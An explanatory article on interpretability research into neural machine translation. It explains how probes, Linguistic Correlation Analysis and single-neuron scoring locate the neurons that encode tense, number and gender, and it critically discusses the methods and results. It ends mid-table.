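# Finding the Neurons That Encode Tense, Number and Gender in Neural Machine Translation

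## Translation networks, neurons and grammatical features

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network that learns to translate from large collections of sentences paired with their translations. The network represents each word of the source sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. These numbers result from training aimed only at better translation, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance. Still, a network that regularly translates "supported" into a Spanish past tense has to represent the verb's tense somewhere. Since 2018 researchers have asked whether single positions in the vector, which they call neurons, hold grammatical information such as tense, number and gender. They are partly curious about how the networks work, but knowing which neurons carry gender might also help them correct a system that translates every doctor as male.

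### One sentence through the network

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", which in Spanish becomes "El Comité apoyó los esfuerzos de las autoridades". Its networks follow a design that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). An encoder produces a vector for each English word, a decoder produces the Spanish sentence, and a mechanism called attention connects the two.

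The network first gives each English word a vector that depends only on that word. Some networks store one vector per word, while others compute it from the word's letters, so that an ending like "-ed" can influence it. Either way, "the" has the same vector before "efforts" as before "authorities", although its Spanish translation is "los" in the first case and "las" in the second.

The encoder then adds context. It is a recurrent network, so it reads the sentence word by word and computes a new state at each step from the current word's vector and the previous state. In the 2014 design, one such network runs left to right and another right to left, and the two states at each word are joined end to end to form that word's encoder vector. The vector for "efforts" therefore depends on the whole sentence, though mostly on the words nearby. Bahdanau's team used states of 1,000 numbers in each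 direction. The first neuron studies used a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network, with states of 500 numbers.

The decoder writes the Spanish one word at a time. Before it produces word i, it computes a score for each English word j, which measures how well that word's vector hⱼ matches the decoder's current state. It turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1 and forms the weighted sum

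cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The decoder uses this sum, its own state and the Spanish word it has just produced to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Bahdanau and colleagues show why the weights are useful with the example of "the man", which their network translated into French as "l'homme". The English article could become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun after it, so the decoder has to give weight to both words. Similarly, to produce "las" in "las autoridades", the decoder needs the information that the coming noun is plural and feminine. Its only information about the English sentence comes from the encoder, so the search for grammatical neurons began there.

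Researchers usually score finished translations with BLEU, commonly reported on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU averages the shares of a translation's single words and longer word sequences that also occur in a professional reference translation, and lowers the result if the translation is too short (Papineni, 2002). According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), it detects large differences reliably but agrees only imperfectly with human judgement, especially among good translations. Attention raised the score of Bahdanau's network from 17.82 to 26.75 on an English-French test.

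These systems were small by later standards. Bau's team trained each network on 500,000 sentence pairs from United Nations documents and left to future work the Transformer architecture, which has since replaced recurrent networks in most translation systems.

### What counts as a neuron

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues define a neuron as one dimension of the vector that the network computes for a word. If the encoder gives word i a vector zᵢ of D numbers, neuron j is the j-th position in that vector, and its activation on word i is the number zᵢⱼ. An encoder layer that produces vectors of 500 numbers has 500 neurons. The table shows invented activations for three words of the example sentence.

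| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | … | Neuron 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supported | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.08 | … | 0.33 |
| efforts | 0.04 | 0.63 | −0.58 | … | −0.21 |
| authorities | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.61 | … | 0.30 |

Each row is the vector for one word, and each column is a neuron. On these three words, neuron 1 looks like a past-tense neuron and neuron 2 like a plural neuron. Neuron 3 separates "efforts" from "authorities", whose Spanish translations differ in gender. Neuron 500 follows no obvious pattern. A researcher would want thousands of words, not three, before calling any column a tense neuron. The values also depend on a word's context. In "a proposal supported by France", "supported" is a participle, so its row would look different.

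If a real network had a column like the first, tense would be localised in one neuron or a few. Tense could also be distributed, so that it can be identified only from many columns together. Real columns can also follow patterns that aren't standard grammatical categories. Bau and colleagues found a neuron that activates strongly on numbers at the beginning of a sentence and hardly at all on numbers elsewhere, apparently because numbers at the beginning mark list items.

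### Tense, number and gender in English and Spanish

Tense places an event in time. English and Spanish both mark it on the verb, as in "supports" and "supported" or "apoya" and "apoyó". The tenses don't match exactly, because Spanish has a second simple past, "apoyaba", for ongoing or habitual actions, and the English "supported" can correspond to either past form.

Number is the difference between one and several. In "the interested party" and "the interested parties", English changes only the noun. Spanish changes every word, from "la parte interesada" to "las partes interesadas". The decoder has to take the number from the English noun and mark it on the Spanish article and adjective as well.

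Every Spanish noun has a gender, and articles and adjectives have to agree with it, as *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (2020) explains. "Esfuerzo" (effort) is masculine and "autoridad" (authority) is feminine, but no English word in the example sentence indicates either gender. English has what *The power of Prompts* (2024) calls notional gender, which appears in words that refer to people, such as "he" and "her". The genders of "esfuerzo" and "autoridad" are facts about Spanish vocabulary, so the network can learn them only from the Spanish half of its training data.

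Nouns for people fall in between. "Doctor" becomes "el doctor" or "la doctora" depending on the doctor's gender, which the English sentence may not specify. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) discusses the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Here "her" refers to the doctor, so a faithful translation begins with "La doctora". The nurse's gender is unknown, but Spanish still requires an article, so the translation must use either "el enfermero" or "la enfermera".

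Translation systems can choose the wrong gender even when the source contains a clear cue. Stanovsky's team ran 3,888 English sentences of this type through six systems, and the 2019 version of Google Translate gave the person the correct gender in Spanish in 53.1% of them. Ambiguous English is only part of the problem. German marks gender on its nouns and articles, but *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) still found translations from German that made a person male despite explicit markers in the source.

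This matters when searching for neurons, because the search needs a list of words labeled with their tense, number or gender. A program that tags English text can supply labels for features that English marks, but labels for the gender of Spanish nouns have to come from the Spanish side. Bau's team used both kinds of label. To find neurons that respond to English tense, they tagged the English words with Spacy, a software library for grammatical analysis. To find neurons through which they might change the Spanish output, they also tagged the Spanish sentences, used a word-alignment program to match each English word with its Spanish counterpart, and gave the English word its counterpart's label.

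The choice of labels determines which properties a search can find. In one English-Spanish network, Bau's team found that neuron 269 has strongly positive activations on "islands", "activities" and "measures" and strongly negative ones on "states", "principles" and "aspects". All six are ordinary plural nouns in English, but in Spanish the first three are feminine (islas, actividades, medidas) and the last three masculine (Estados, principios, aspectos). No set of English labels would have exposed this pattern. The identity of the word explains 80% of the variance in the neuron's activation and the word's position in the sentence explains 0.1%, roughly as one would expect for gender, which in Spanish depends on the noun. However, the name "gender detector" is based on inspecting the activations, and the catalogue of neurons in which it appears gives no score for how well neuron 269 predicts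 gender.

Labels from the Spanish side have their own weaknesses. The gender assigned to an English noun depends on its translation. "Questions" can become "cuestiones", which is feminine, or "temas", which is masculine, so the same English word can carry different labels in different sentences. The alignment program also makes mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues, who used the same program together with automatic analysis of the target language, found that the resulting genders matched human annotations in 87% of cases on average, close to the 90% agreement between annotators. A classifier trained on such labels is still trained partly on errors.

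### Reading grammar from the whole vector

Before anyone ranked single neurons by grammatical feature, researchers asked whether a word's whole vector of activations contained grammatical information. They used a probe, a separate classifier that learns to predict a grammatical label from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained a translation network, ran sentences through its encoder and stored each word's vector, then trained a probe to predict the word's tag from that vector. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors must contain information from which the tags can be worked out.

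The networks were two-layer LSTMs with 500-number states, trained on transcripts of TED talks. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Belinkov's team had it predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) and its full morphological tag, which combines features such as number, gender and tense. Automatic taggers supplied the labels. The Arabic data had 1,969 different full tags and the German data 214. The table gives the part-of-speech results for networks that translate into English, both with word vectors stored whole and with vectors computed from letters.

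| Source language | Probe accuracy, whole words | Probe accuracy, letters | BLEU, whole words | BLEU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 89.62% | 95.35% | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| German | 93.54% | 94.63% | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| French | 94.61% | 95.55% | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Czech | 75.71% | 79.10% | 23.2 | 25.4 |

Full tags are harder to predict. On Arabic, the probe reached 67.66% with whole words as input and 81.66% with letters, close to the 84.1% of a program built for Arabic tagging. Letters help most with rare words, because a word's endings are informative even when the word hardly appears in the training data.

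Such figures are impressive only to the extent that they beat a much cruder method. Most words have one usual tag, and Dalvi and colleagues found, for German text in a similar set-up, that giving each word its most frequent part-of-speech tag was right 89.3% of the time. Their probe scored 93.6%. The vectors therefore contain more than a dictionary would, but the probe's margin is only 4.3 points.

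The 2017 study also gives evidence about which layers to search for grammatical neurons. In the German network, accuracy on full tags was 87.6% for the word vectors before the encoder, 89.5% after the first layer and 88.7% after the second. In the Arabic-Hebrew system, however, a second layer improved translation by 1.11 BLEU points. Belinkov's team suggest that lower layers represent the form of words and higher layers represent more of their meaning. A year later, Bau's team searched for single neurons only in the top layer, which by this measure was a slightly worse place to look for tense or number.

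Belinkov and colleagues also found that a network represents less of the source grammar when it translates into a richly inflected language, contrary to what one might expect. A probe on the German encoder reached 93.5% when the network translated into English and 92.7% when it translated into Arabic. It reached only 89.3% when the network was trained to reproduce its German input. An Arabic network trained to copy its input reproduced the test sentences almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation networks. This makes sense, since copying "supported" requires no information about its tense. The grammar that encoder vectors hold depends on the training task, and neurons found in one network may not have counterparts in a network trained for a different task.

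However, accuracy on the whole vector doesn't show which neurons carry the information. A probe that scores 93% on 500 numbers may be using three of them or all 500. This probe is also hard to inspect because its hidden layer mixes the inputs; Dalvi's team later chose a linear probe so that they could rank neurons by its weights. It is also unclear whether the decoder uses what the probe detects. In speech translation, *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports translations with the wrong gender even though a probe had correctly identified the speaker's gender from the network's activations.

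Earlier work had given some evidence that single neurons were worth studying. *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (Shi, Knight and Yuret, 2016) found individual units in translation networks that track length, and other researchers found neurons in language models that respond to brackets or to the sentiment of a text. But length is an easy case, because it is a single quantity that grows by one with every word. No comparable rule predicts the gender of a Spanish noun from its English counterpart, so the network has to learn gender noun by noun.

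## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe

In 2018 Dalvi and colleagues introduced Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA), which ranks neurons using a linear probe, which has no hidden layer. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and sums the results, using a separate set of weights for each grammatical label. After training the probe, a researcher sorts the neurons by the size of their weights for a label and treats the top ones as the neurons for that label. The name is a little misleading because the method doesn't compute a correlation coefficient.

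### Training the probe

Like the probe of Belinkov's team, this one learns from stored encoder activations and labels from an automatic tagger. In the experiments of Dalvi's team, 50 neurons were 2.5% of the total, so each word had 2,000 activations. That fits a two-layer encoder that reads in both directions, with 500 neurons per direction in each layer.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. For each label l it has a list of weights θₗ, one per neuron. It multiplies these by the activations zᵢ of word i, adds up the products to get a score, and turns the scores of all labels into probabilities:

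P(l | word i) = exp(θₗ · zᵢ) / Σₘ exp(θₘ · zᵢ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all labels m, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an encoder has only four neurons and the probe has two labels, past and present. The weights below are invented.

| Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| past | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| present | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

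Suppose the four neurons have activations of 0.71, −0.05, 0.08 and 0.33 for the word "supported". Its score for past is 2.0 × 0.71 + (−0.5) × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 1.54. Its score for present is about −0.88. The formula turns these scores into a 92% probability of past, almost entirely because of neuron 1.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(lᵢ | word i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

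where lᵢ is the correct label of word i and the last two sums run over all the weights. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. A word whose correct label gets 92% adds 0.09 to it, and a word whose correct label gets 10% adds 2.3. The other terms penalise large weights. Their combination is known as the elastic net, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine its strength.

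### What the penalties do

*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduced the elastic net penalty for problems like finding the relevant genes among thousands when many genes' expression levels are correlated. It combines two penalties. The L1 (lasso) penalty, on the weights' absolute values, can reduce a weight to exactly zero, so it selects a subset of the inputs. The L2 (ridge) penalty, on their squares, shrinks the weights but keeps every input.

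Ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated inputs shows the difference between the L1 and L2 penalties. Together they shrink a weight b to (|b| − λ₁/2) / (1 + λ₂), keeping its sign, or to zero if |b| is below λ₁/2. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1, a weight of 3 becomes 1 and a weight of 0.8 becomes 0. The L2 penalty alone would shrink them to 1.5 and 0.4.

Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected some properties to sit in single neurons and others in groups. They tested combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ on English part-of-speech tags. Without penalties, the probe tagged 94.01% of words correctly. An L1 penalty of 0.001 alone reduced this to 82.80%, and one of 0.01 reduced it to 47.73%. An L2 penalty of 0.01 alone reduced it only to 91.28%. The team chose 0.00001 for both constants, which gave 93.40%, and used these values in all their experiments, so the penalties for the French and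 German morphology probes were the ones selected on English part-of-speech tagging.

A later version of the method chooses the constants separately for each task. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, give each pair of values the score

S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_all)

Here A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, A_none is its accuracy without penalties, and A_all is its accuracy with them. The score favours penalties that separate top neurons from bottom ones without lowering accuracy much. This is sensible, but it weakens a test that the study uses to validate its rankings, because the test also compares the top and bottom 20%, and the search has already selected for a large difference between them.

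### From weights to a ranking

LCA ranks neurons by the absolute values of their weights for a given label. A weight of −1.2 ranks as high as one of 1.2, since strong evidence against a label is as useful to the probe as strong evidence for it. The researcher then keeps the top neurons that together make up a chosen share of the weight mass, which is the sum of the label's absolute weights.

A ranking for all labels together takes another step, which the 2018 paper sets out as Algorithm 1:

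1. Start with an empty list and a small percentage p of the weight mass.
2. For every label, select the top neurons that together reach p percent of that label's mass.
3. Pool the selections and append to the list any neurons that it doesn't yet contain.
4. Raise p and repeat until it reaches 100.

In the four-neuron example, the absolute weights for each label add up to 3.0. For past, the order is neurons 1, 2, 3, 4, with running totals of 2.0, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0. For present, the order is neurons 2, 1, 3, 4, with running totals of 1.5, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0. The table shows the algorithm's results at three percentages.

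| Share of mass | Total to reach | Selected for past | Selected for present | New in the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | none |
| 95% | 2.85 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 and 4 |

The selection includes the neuron that takes the total over the threshold. Otherwise no neuron would be selected for the past tense at 25%, because neuron 1 alone holds two thirds of that label's mass. The paper's description is unclear on this detail, but it can be confirmed in the published code. The code is part of *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018), a toolkit for ranking neurons, displaying their activations on a text, switching them off and changing their values. The toolkit has since become a Python library for Transformer models. Its documentation lists support for OpenNMT-py, a program for training translation networks, as a planned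 feature.

According to the comments in the NeuroX code, neurons that enter the list at the same percentage are in arbitrary order. Raising p in smaller steps separates some of them. With steps of one percentage point, neuron 3 enters at 84% and neuron 4 at 94%, but neurons 1 and 2 always enter together because each has the largest weight for one of the labels. With dozens of labels, the top of a merged list can contain dozens of neurons in arbitrary order, so a neuron's exact rank for morphology as a whole can be arbitrary even though its rank for a single label, such as the past tense, is well defined.

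### Why a weight doesn't measure information

Dalvi and colleagues say on their conference poster that the learned weights represent which neurons are important for a property. This is the central assumption of LCA, and it can fail in several ways.

A neuron's rank depends partly on the scale of its activations. If neuron 4's activations were one tenth as large for every word, it would carry the same information, and a probe without penalties could make the same predictions by raising the neuron's weights tenfold, because 2.0 × 0.033 equals 0.2 × 0.33. Neuron 4 would then move from the bottom of the past ranking to a tie with neuron 1. But a weight ten times as large adds ten times as much to an L1 penalty and a hundred times as much to an L2 penalty, so a penalised probe may use other neurons instead.

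Every activation in an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, which limits differences in scale, but one neuron may use the whole range while another stays close to zero. Zou and Hastie remove these differences by rescaling all inputs to the same mean and spread before fitting. The loss in the LCA paper uses the activations as they are, and the training function in NeuroX does not rescale the activations it receives.

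Duplicate neurons cause a different problem. If two neurons have identical activations, only the sum of their weights affects the probe's predictions.

| Weights of the two neurons | L1 penalty (sum of absolute values) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The L1 penalty is the same for every split, so a probe with only this penalty could rank one neuron at the top and its twin at the bottom. The L2 penalty is smallest for an even split. Zou and Hastie prove both results for linear regression, and the same reasoning applies to LCA's probe.

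An even split ranks the twins equally, but it lowers both of them relative to other neurons. If the network contained ten copies of neuron 1, the elastic net would divide the weight of 2.0 among them, giving each about 0.2. In the ranking for past, neuron 2 (0.5) and neuron 3 (0.3) would come first, and together they would exceed 25% of the mass. The selection at 25% would then contain none of the ten neurons that matter most for tense. So copies of a signal become harder for LCA to find as their number grows.

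Real neurons are more often similar than identical. Zou and Hastie show that if two inputs have correlation r and their weights have the same sign, the weights can differ by at most √(2(1 − r)) / λ₂, relative to the size of the data. This limit loosens as λ₂ shrinks, so a weak L2 penalty does little to guarantee that similar neurons get similar weights.

A neuron can get a large weight without carrying any information about the label. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of a tense signal and a signal for the word's position in the sentence, while neuron B's activation is the position signal alone. The probe can recover tense perfectly by computing A − B, which gives both neurons weights of the same size, even though B only helps by removing the position signal from A and contains nothing about tense. This is plausible because Dalvi's team found neurons that follow position closely.

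Brain researchers have long faced this problem. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which predicts people's reaction times from near-infrared measurements of the brain, warns that channels can receive strong weights only because they help remove noise from other channels. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) explains which methods allow conclusions about the underlying processes. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations*, a study of electrical brain activity, uses one remedy. It multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the data before displaying them, a step that LCA lacks. The result measures how strongly each channel varies together with the classifier's score. In the example above, neuron B would get a value of zero if tense is unrelated to position.

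Finally, probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' weights. In the example with four neurons, neuron 3 has weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and neuron 4 has weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Both differences are 0.1, so a unit of activation in either neuron moves the choice between past and present by the same amount, yet LCA ranks neuron 3 above neuron 4 for both labels. Penalties reduce this problem, because adding the same amount to both labels' weights usually increases the penalty without changing the probabilities, but the effect is small when the penalties are weak.

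A large weight is still a fair sign that a neuron encodes the property if activations have similar scales and few neurons duplicate or correct one another. A given network may not meet these conditions, so the rankings need to be tested separately.

### The neurons that LCA found

Dalvi and colleagues applied LCA to recurrent translation networks built from two-layer LSTMs with attention. They used 2 million sentences from United Nations documents for English-French and French-English, and data from IWSLT, a workshop on translating speech, for German-English. They split the data for each language pair into three parts and trained one network on each. For comparison, they also trained LSTM language models, which predict the next word of a text, on the source sentences. They trained the probes on 20,000 tagged sentences from the translation data and tested them on 4,000 others.

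The clearest example for tense is neuron 1902, which ranked near the top for English verbs. According to the paper, it has high positive activations on third-person singular present-tense verbs and strongly negative ones on past-tense verbs. A single neuron could therefore help predict two labels, with weights of opposite sign, like neuron 1 in the invented example.

The example sentence for neuron 1902 leaves some doubt about what the neuron responds to. The neuron's activation is positive on "Supports" and negative on "misappropriated", but "misappropriated" is a participle in "funds misappropriated under the Qadhafi regime", not a past tense. The neuron might respond to the ending "-ed", or to a wider class of verb forms that includes the past tense. One sentence isn't enough to tell which, and the paper gives no score for how well the neuron alone separates present from past.

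Later lists of the words that most strongly activate top neurons also include some that don't fit. In XLNet, a Transformer language model, Durrani and colleagues list a neuron for third-person singular verbs whose top words include "achieves" and "lapses" but also "installments", a plural noun. A neuron for "-ing" verbs in RoBERTa, another such model, responds to "turning" and "seeing" but also to "bonuses". Some neurons in the 2018 translators seem more consistent. The ten words that most activate neuron 1590 are all numbers, and the top ten for neuron 1925 are nine months and "presidential".

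Dalvi's team also compared rankings for coarse and fine labels. The French part-of-speech tags include one for verbs in the future tense, and its ranking identified a single neuron. The morphological tags divide the future tense further, into categories such as third-person singular and third-person plural. The neurons for these narrower tags corresponded to the single future-tense neuron. The team concludes that the network captures a hierarchy of properties and distributes its neurons accordingly. But the labels also form a hierarchy, because every word with a future singular tag also has the general future tag. Probes trained on nested labels would tend to share neurons even if the network had no such organisation.

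Properties also differ in how many neurons they need. For each label, the team counted the top neurons that hold 25% of its weight mass. Full stops, English question adverbs such as "when" and German postpositions needed fewer than 10, and months of the year needed just a couple. Nouns, adjectives and verbs, including the French simple past, needed several dozen. Durrani and colleagues found the same contrast in Transformer language models and attributed it to the variety of contexts in which nouns and verbs occur.

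That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that we shouldn't expect to find a single tense neuron. But the count measures how evenly the probe spreads its weights, and the elastic net spreads weight evenly over similar neurons. So a high count can mean either that a property consists of many different pieces of information or that the network holds many copies of one piece.

### Masking and retraining

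Dalvi and colleagues checked their rankings with two tests. In masking, they used the trained probe but set all activations in the test data to zero except those of the top or bottom 10%, 15% or 20% of neurons. In retraining, they trained a new probe on only the selected neurons. The table shows the masking results for full morphological tags, which are the most relevant to tense, number and gender. Scores are the percentage of words tagged correctly.

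| Network | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 15% | Bottom 15% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, translation | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 39.0 | 20.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 |
| German, translation | 87.3 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 33.3 | 20.8 | 53.2 | 29.3 |
| French, language model | 90.1 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 45.1 | 15.5 | 58.4 | 19.0 |
| German, language model | 86.5 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.8 | 19.2 |

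Retraining gives a very different picture.

| Network | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 15% | Bottom 15% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, translation | 88.0 | 73.5 | 65.8 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 75.1 |
| German, translation | 87.3 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| French, language model | 90.1 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| German, language model | 86.5 | 78.3 | 66.1 | 81.6 | 72.4 | 83.0 | 77.1 |

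The top neurons do better than the bottom ones in every comparison, so the ranking isn't arbitrary, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the test. The top 10% of neurons in the French translation network give 25.2% accuracy after masking and 73.5% after retraining, although the neurons and their activations are the same in both tests.

This is because masking keeps the weights that the probe learned when it had every neuron available. If the probe computes tense as A − B and the experimenter sets B to zero, only A remains, which mixes tense with position. Retraining fits new weights to A alone. Masking therefore shows how much one particular probe relied on the neurons outside the selection, while retraining shows how much a probe could learn from the neurons inside it.

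The low accuracy after masking means that the original probe spread its weights well beyond the top 200 neurons. After retraining, the bottom 200 neurons of the French translation network give 65.8%, 7.7 points less than the top 200. In the German network the gap is 3.9 points. If both French probes were tested on the same words, both must have been right on at least 39% of them. The two sets of neurons therefore overlap considerably in what they can predict, so much of the information is redundant, or available in more than one place.

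However, the French probe retrained on the top 20% of neurons (400 neurons) still scores 7.4 points below the probe that uses all neurons, so some distinctions evidently depend on neurons outside this group. The tags seem to be encoded redundantly for most words and spread across more neurons for the rest, which gives little reason to call any small set of neurons "the morphology neurons".

Part-of-speech tags are encoded more compactly. A probe retrained on the top 10% of neurons in the German translation network reaches 91.4% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for all neurons and 77.1% for the bottom 10%. For English, the three figures are 89.1%, 93.5% and 80.6%.

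These accuracies should be compared with a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. Dalvi and colleagues write that their probes beat this baseline in every case except French part-of-speech tags in the language model, where the probe scored 92.4% and the baseline 92.8%. But in their table of results, the probe also scored below the baseline on French morphological tags in the translation network, at 88.0% compared with 89.5%.

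The omission matters because the comparison was meant to show that the weights are worth interpreting. A score below the baseline gives no evidence that the activations contain more grammar than a list of words with their usual tags, and some of the top neurons may just help the probe recognise common words. The low score doesn't prove that the encoder lacks French morphology, though, since the probe's only input is activations, not the word itself. The German probe beats its baseline, with 87.3% against 83.7%, but when retrained on the top 20% of neurons it falls just short at 83.5%. No probe in the retraining table that uses only part of the neurons reaches the baseline for its language.

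The tables also show larger gaps between top and bottom neurons in language models than in translation networks. Averaged over the part-of-speech tasks and a task on word meanings, the gap for 10% of neurons after retraining was 25.5 points in language models and 12.8 in translation networks. Dalvi's team speculate that translation networks distribute information more widely, but caution that the language models read in only one direction, while the translation encoders read in both. If the language models also had states of 500 numbers, they had half as many neurons, so 10% was 100 neurons in the language models and 200 in the translation networks. The choice of neurons would tend to matter more when fewer are selected, whatever the type of model.

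Later results for Transformers suggest even more redundancy. Durrani and colleagues joined the 13 layers of the language model BERT into a vector of 9,984 neurons per word and predicted English part-of-speech tags, some of which mark tense or number. The full probe reached 96.16%. Probes retrained on 5% of the neurons reached 95.92% with the top-ranked neurons, 94.12% with random ones and 93.20% with the bottom-ranked ones. In a multilingual version of BERT, the corresponding figures for German were 93.42%, 93.30% and 93.01%. When random neurons do almost as well as the selected ones, high accuracy is weak evidence that the ranking is right, and later tests of rankings had to address this problem.

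Masking and retraining also don't measure any effect on translation, because both change only what the probe receives. In one experiment, Dalvi's team set neurons in the English-French network to zero in the order of the part-of-speech ranking and measured the BLEU score of its translations. They compared this with a second ranking method, which compares neurons across independently trained networks. The score fell faster with the part-of-speech ranking than when they started with the second method's least important neurons, but more slowly than when they started with its most important ones. So neurons that help a probe with grammar also affect translation, though they aren't the ones that affect it most. The experiment used rankings for parts of speech and word meanings, not for tense, number or gender.

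### Tags that combine several features

The morphological labels also make it hard to identify a neuron specific to tense or gender, because each label combines several features. The French tag V--F3s, for example, marks a third-person singular verb in the future tense. A neuron with a large weight for this tag might respond to any of these features, or to verbs in general.

Accuracy on full tags has the same ambiguity. If the probe labels a future singular verb as future plural, the answer counts as wrong even though the tense is right. Accuracy on tense alone could therefore be much higher than the 88.0% for French. That figure also averages over all words, including the many that have neither tense nor gender.

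It would help to compare a neuron's weights for related tags. The difference between its weights for the future singular and the future plural gives some information about number, because the two tags agree in everything else. A more direct approach is to train a probe only on verbs, labelled as past or present, as in the example with four neurons. The French part-of-speech tags come closer to isolating tense than the morphological ones, since they separate the simple past and the future without dividing them by number. But the probe still has to distinguish these verbs from nouns, articles and punctuation as well as from verbs in other tenses, and a neuron that marks verbs of every tense helps with the first of these tasks.

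There is even less evidence for gender. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that users of the toolkit could find the neurons responsible for gender and change their values to make a translation model produce the desired gender, but they report no experiment.

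## Single-neuron scores and neurons that recur across models

LCA scores a neuron by its weight in a probe that takes all the neurons as input. Bau and colleagues instead scored each neuron by how well its activation alone predicts a grammatical label. They also ranked neurons without any labels, by checking which ones have a counterpart in separately trained networks.

### Scoring one neuron at a time

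To score a neuron for tense, a researcher collects its activations on words labelled as past or present and computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations for each label. This gives one bell curve per label, and a new activation gets the label whose curve fits it best. Bau's team call this a Gaussian mixture model, with one component for each label. If πₗ is the share of words with label l, and N is the height of the label's bell curve at x, the probability of label l for an activation x is

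P(l | x) = πₗ N(x; μₗ, σₗ²) / Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²)

where the sum runs over all labels k. Suppose a neuron's activations have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on present-tense verbs, and a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on past-tense verbs. If both tenses are equally common, an activation of 0.1 gives a 75% probability of present, because the present curve is about three times as high at that point.

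The neuron's score is the F1 of these predictions, which is the harmonic mean of their precision and recall. A perfect neuron would score 1. Suppose a text contains 100 past-tense verbs, and the model labels 80 words as past, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.67.

This method avoids several of LCA's problems. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten scales the means and standard deviations by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same. Duplicate neurons get identical scores, and a neuron that only removes noise from another one scores no better than chance. However, the method misses information that neurons carry jointly. If a probe can recover tense only by subtracting one neuron's activation from another's, both neurons may score poorly.

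A large gap between the scores of a network's best and second-best neurons for a property suggests that the property is localised. Bau and colleagues report both scores for detecting words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In one English-Russian network, the best neuron has an F1 of 0.81 and the second best 0.15, so only one neuron detects these words well on its own. In one English-French network, the scores are 0.35 and 0.33, so no neuron stands out.

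### Matching neurons between networks

Neuron 8 of one network has no particular relation to neuron 8 of another, since training starts from random weights and any neuron could end up with any role. Bau's team reasoned that different networks will still learn the same property if it matters for translation, and that neurons encoding it will have counterparts in other networks. Searching for these counterparts doesn't require a tagger, so it can also find patterns that nobody has thought to label.

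The experiments used 18 networks, three for each of five target languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish) and three that copy English sentences. Each had 500 neurons in its top layer and computed English word vectors from the words' letters. The three networks for each language learned from different sets of 500,000 United Nations sentences.

Two of the rankings use the Pearson correlation ρ between the activations of two neurons on the same words. For neuron i of one network, the maximum and minimum correlation scores are

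MaxCorr(xᵢ) = maxₘ maxⱼ |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼᵐ)|

MinCorr(xᵢ) = minₘ maxⱼ |ρ(xᵢ, xⱼᵐ)|

where m runs over the other networks and j over the neurons of network m. Both scores begin by finding the neuron's best match in every other network. MaxCorr then keeps the strongest of these matches, and MinCorr keeps the weakest.

The scores can rank neurons differently even with three small networks. The table below gives invented correlations between two neurons in network 1, A and B, and the neurons of networks 2 and 3.

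| | Network 2, neuron C | Network 2, neuron D | Network 3, neuron E | Network 3, neuron F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
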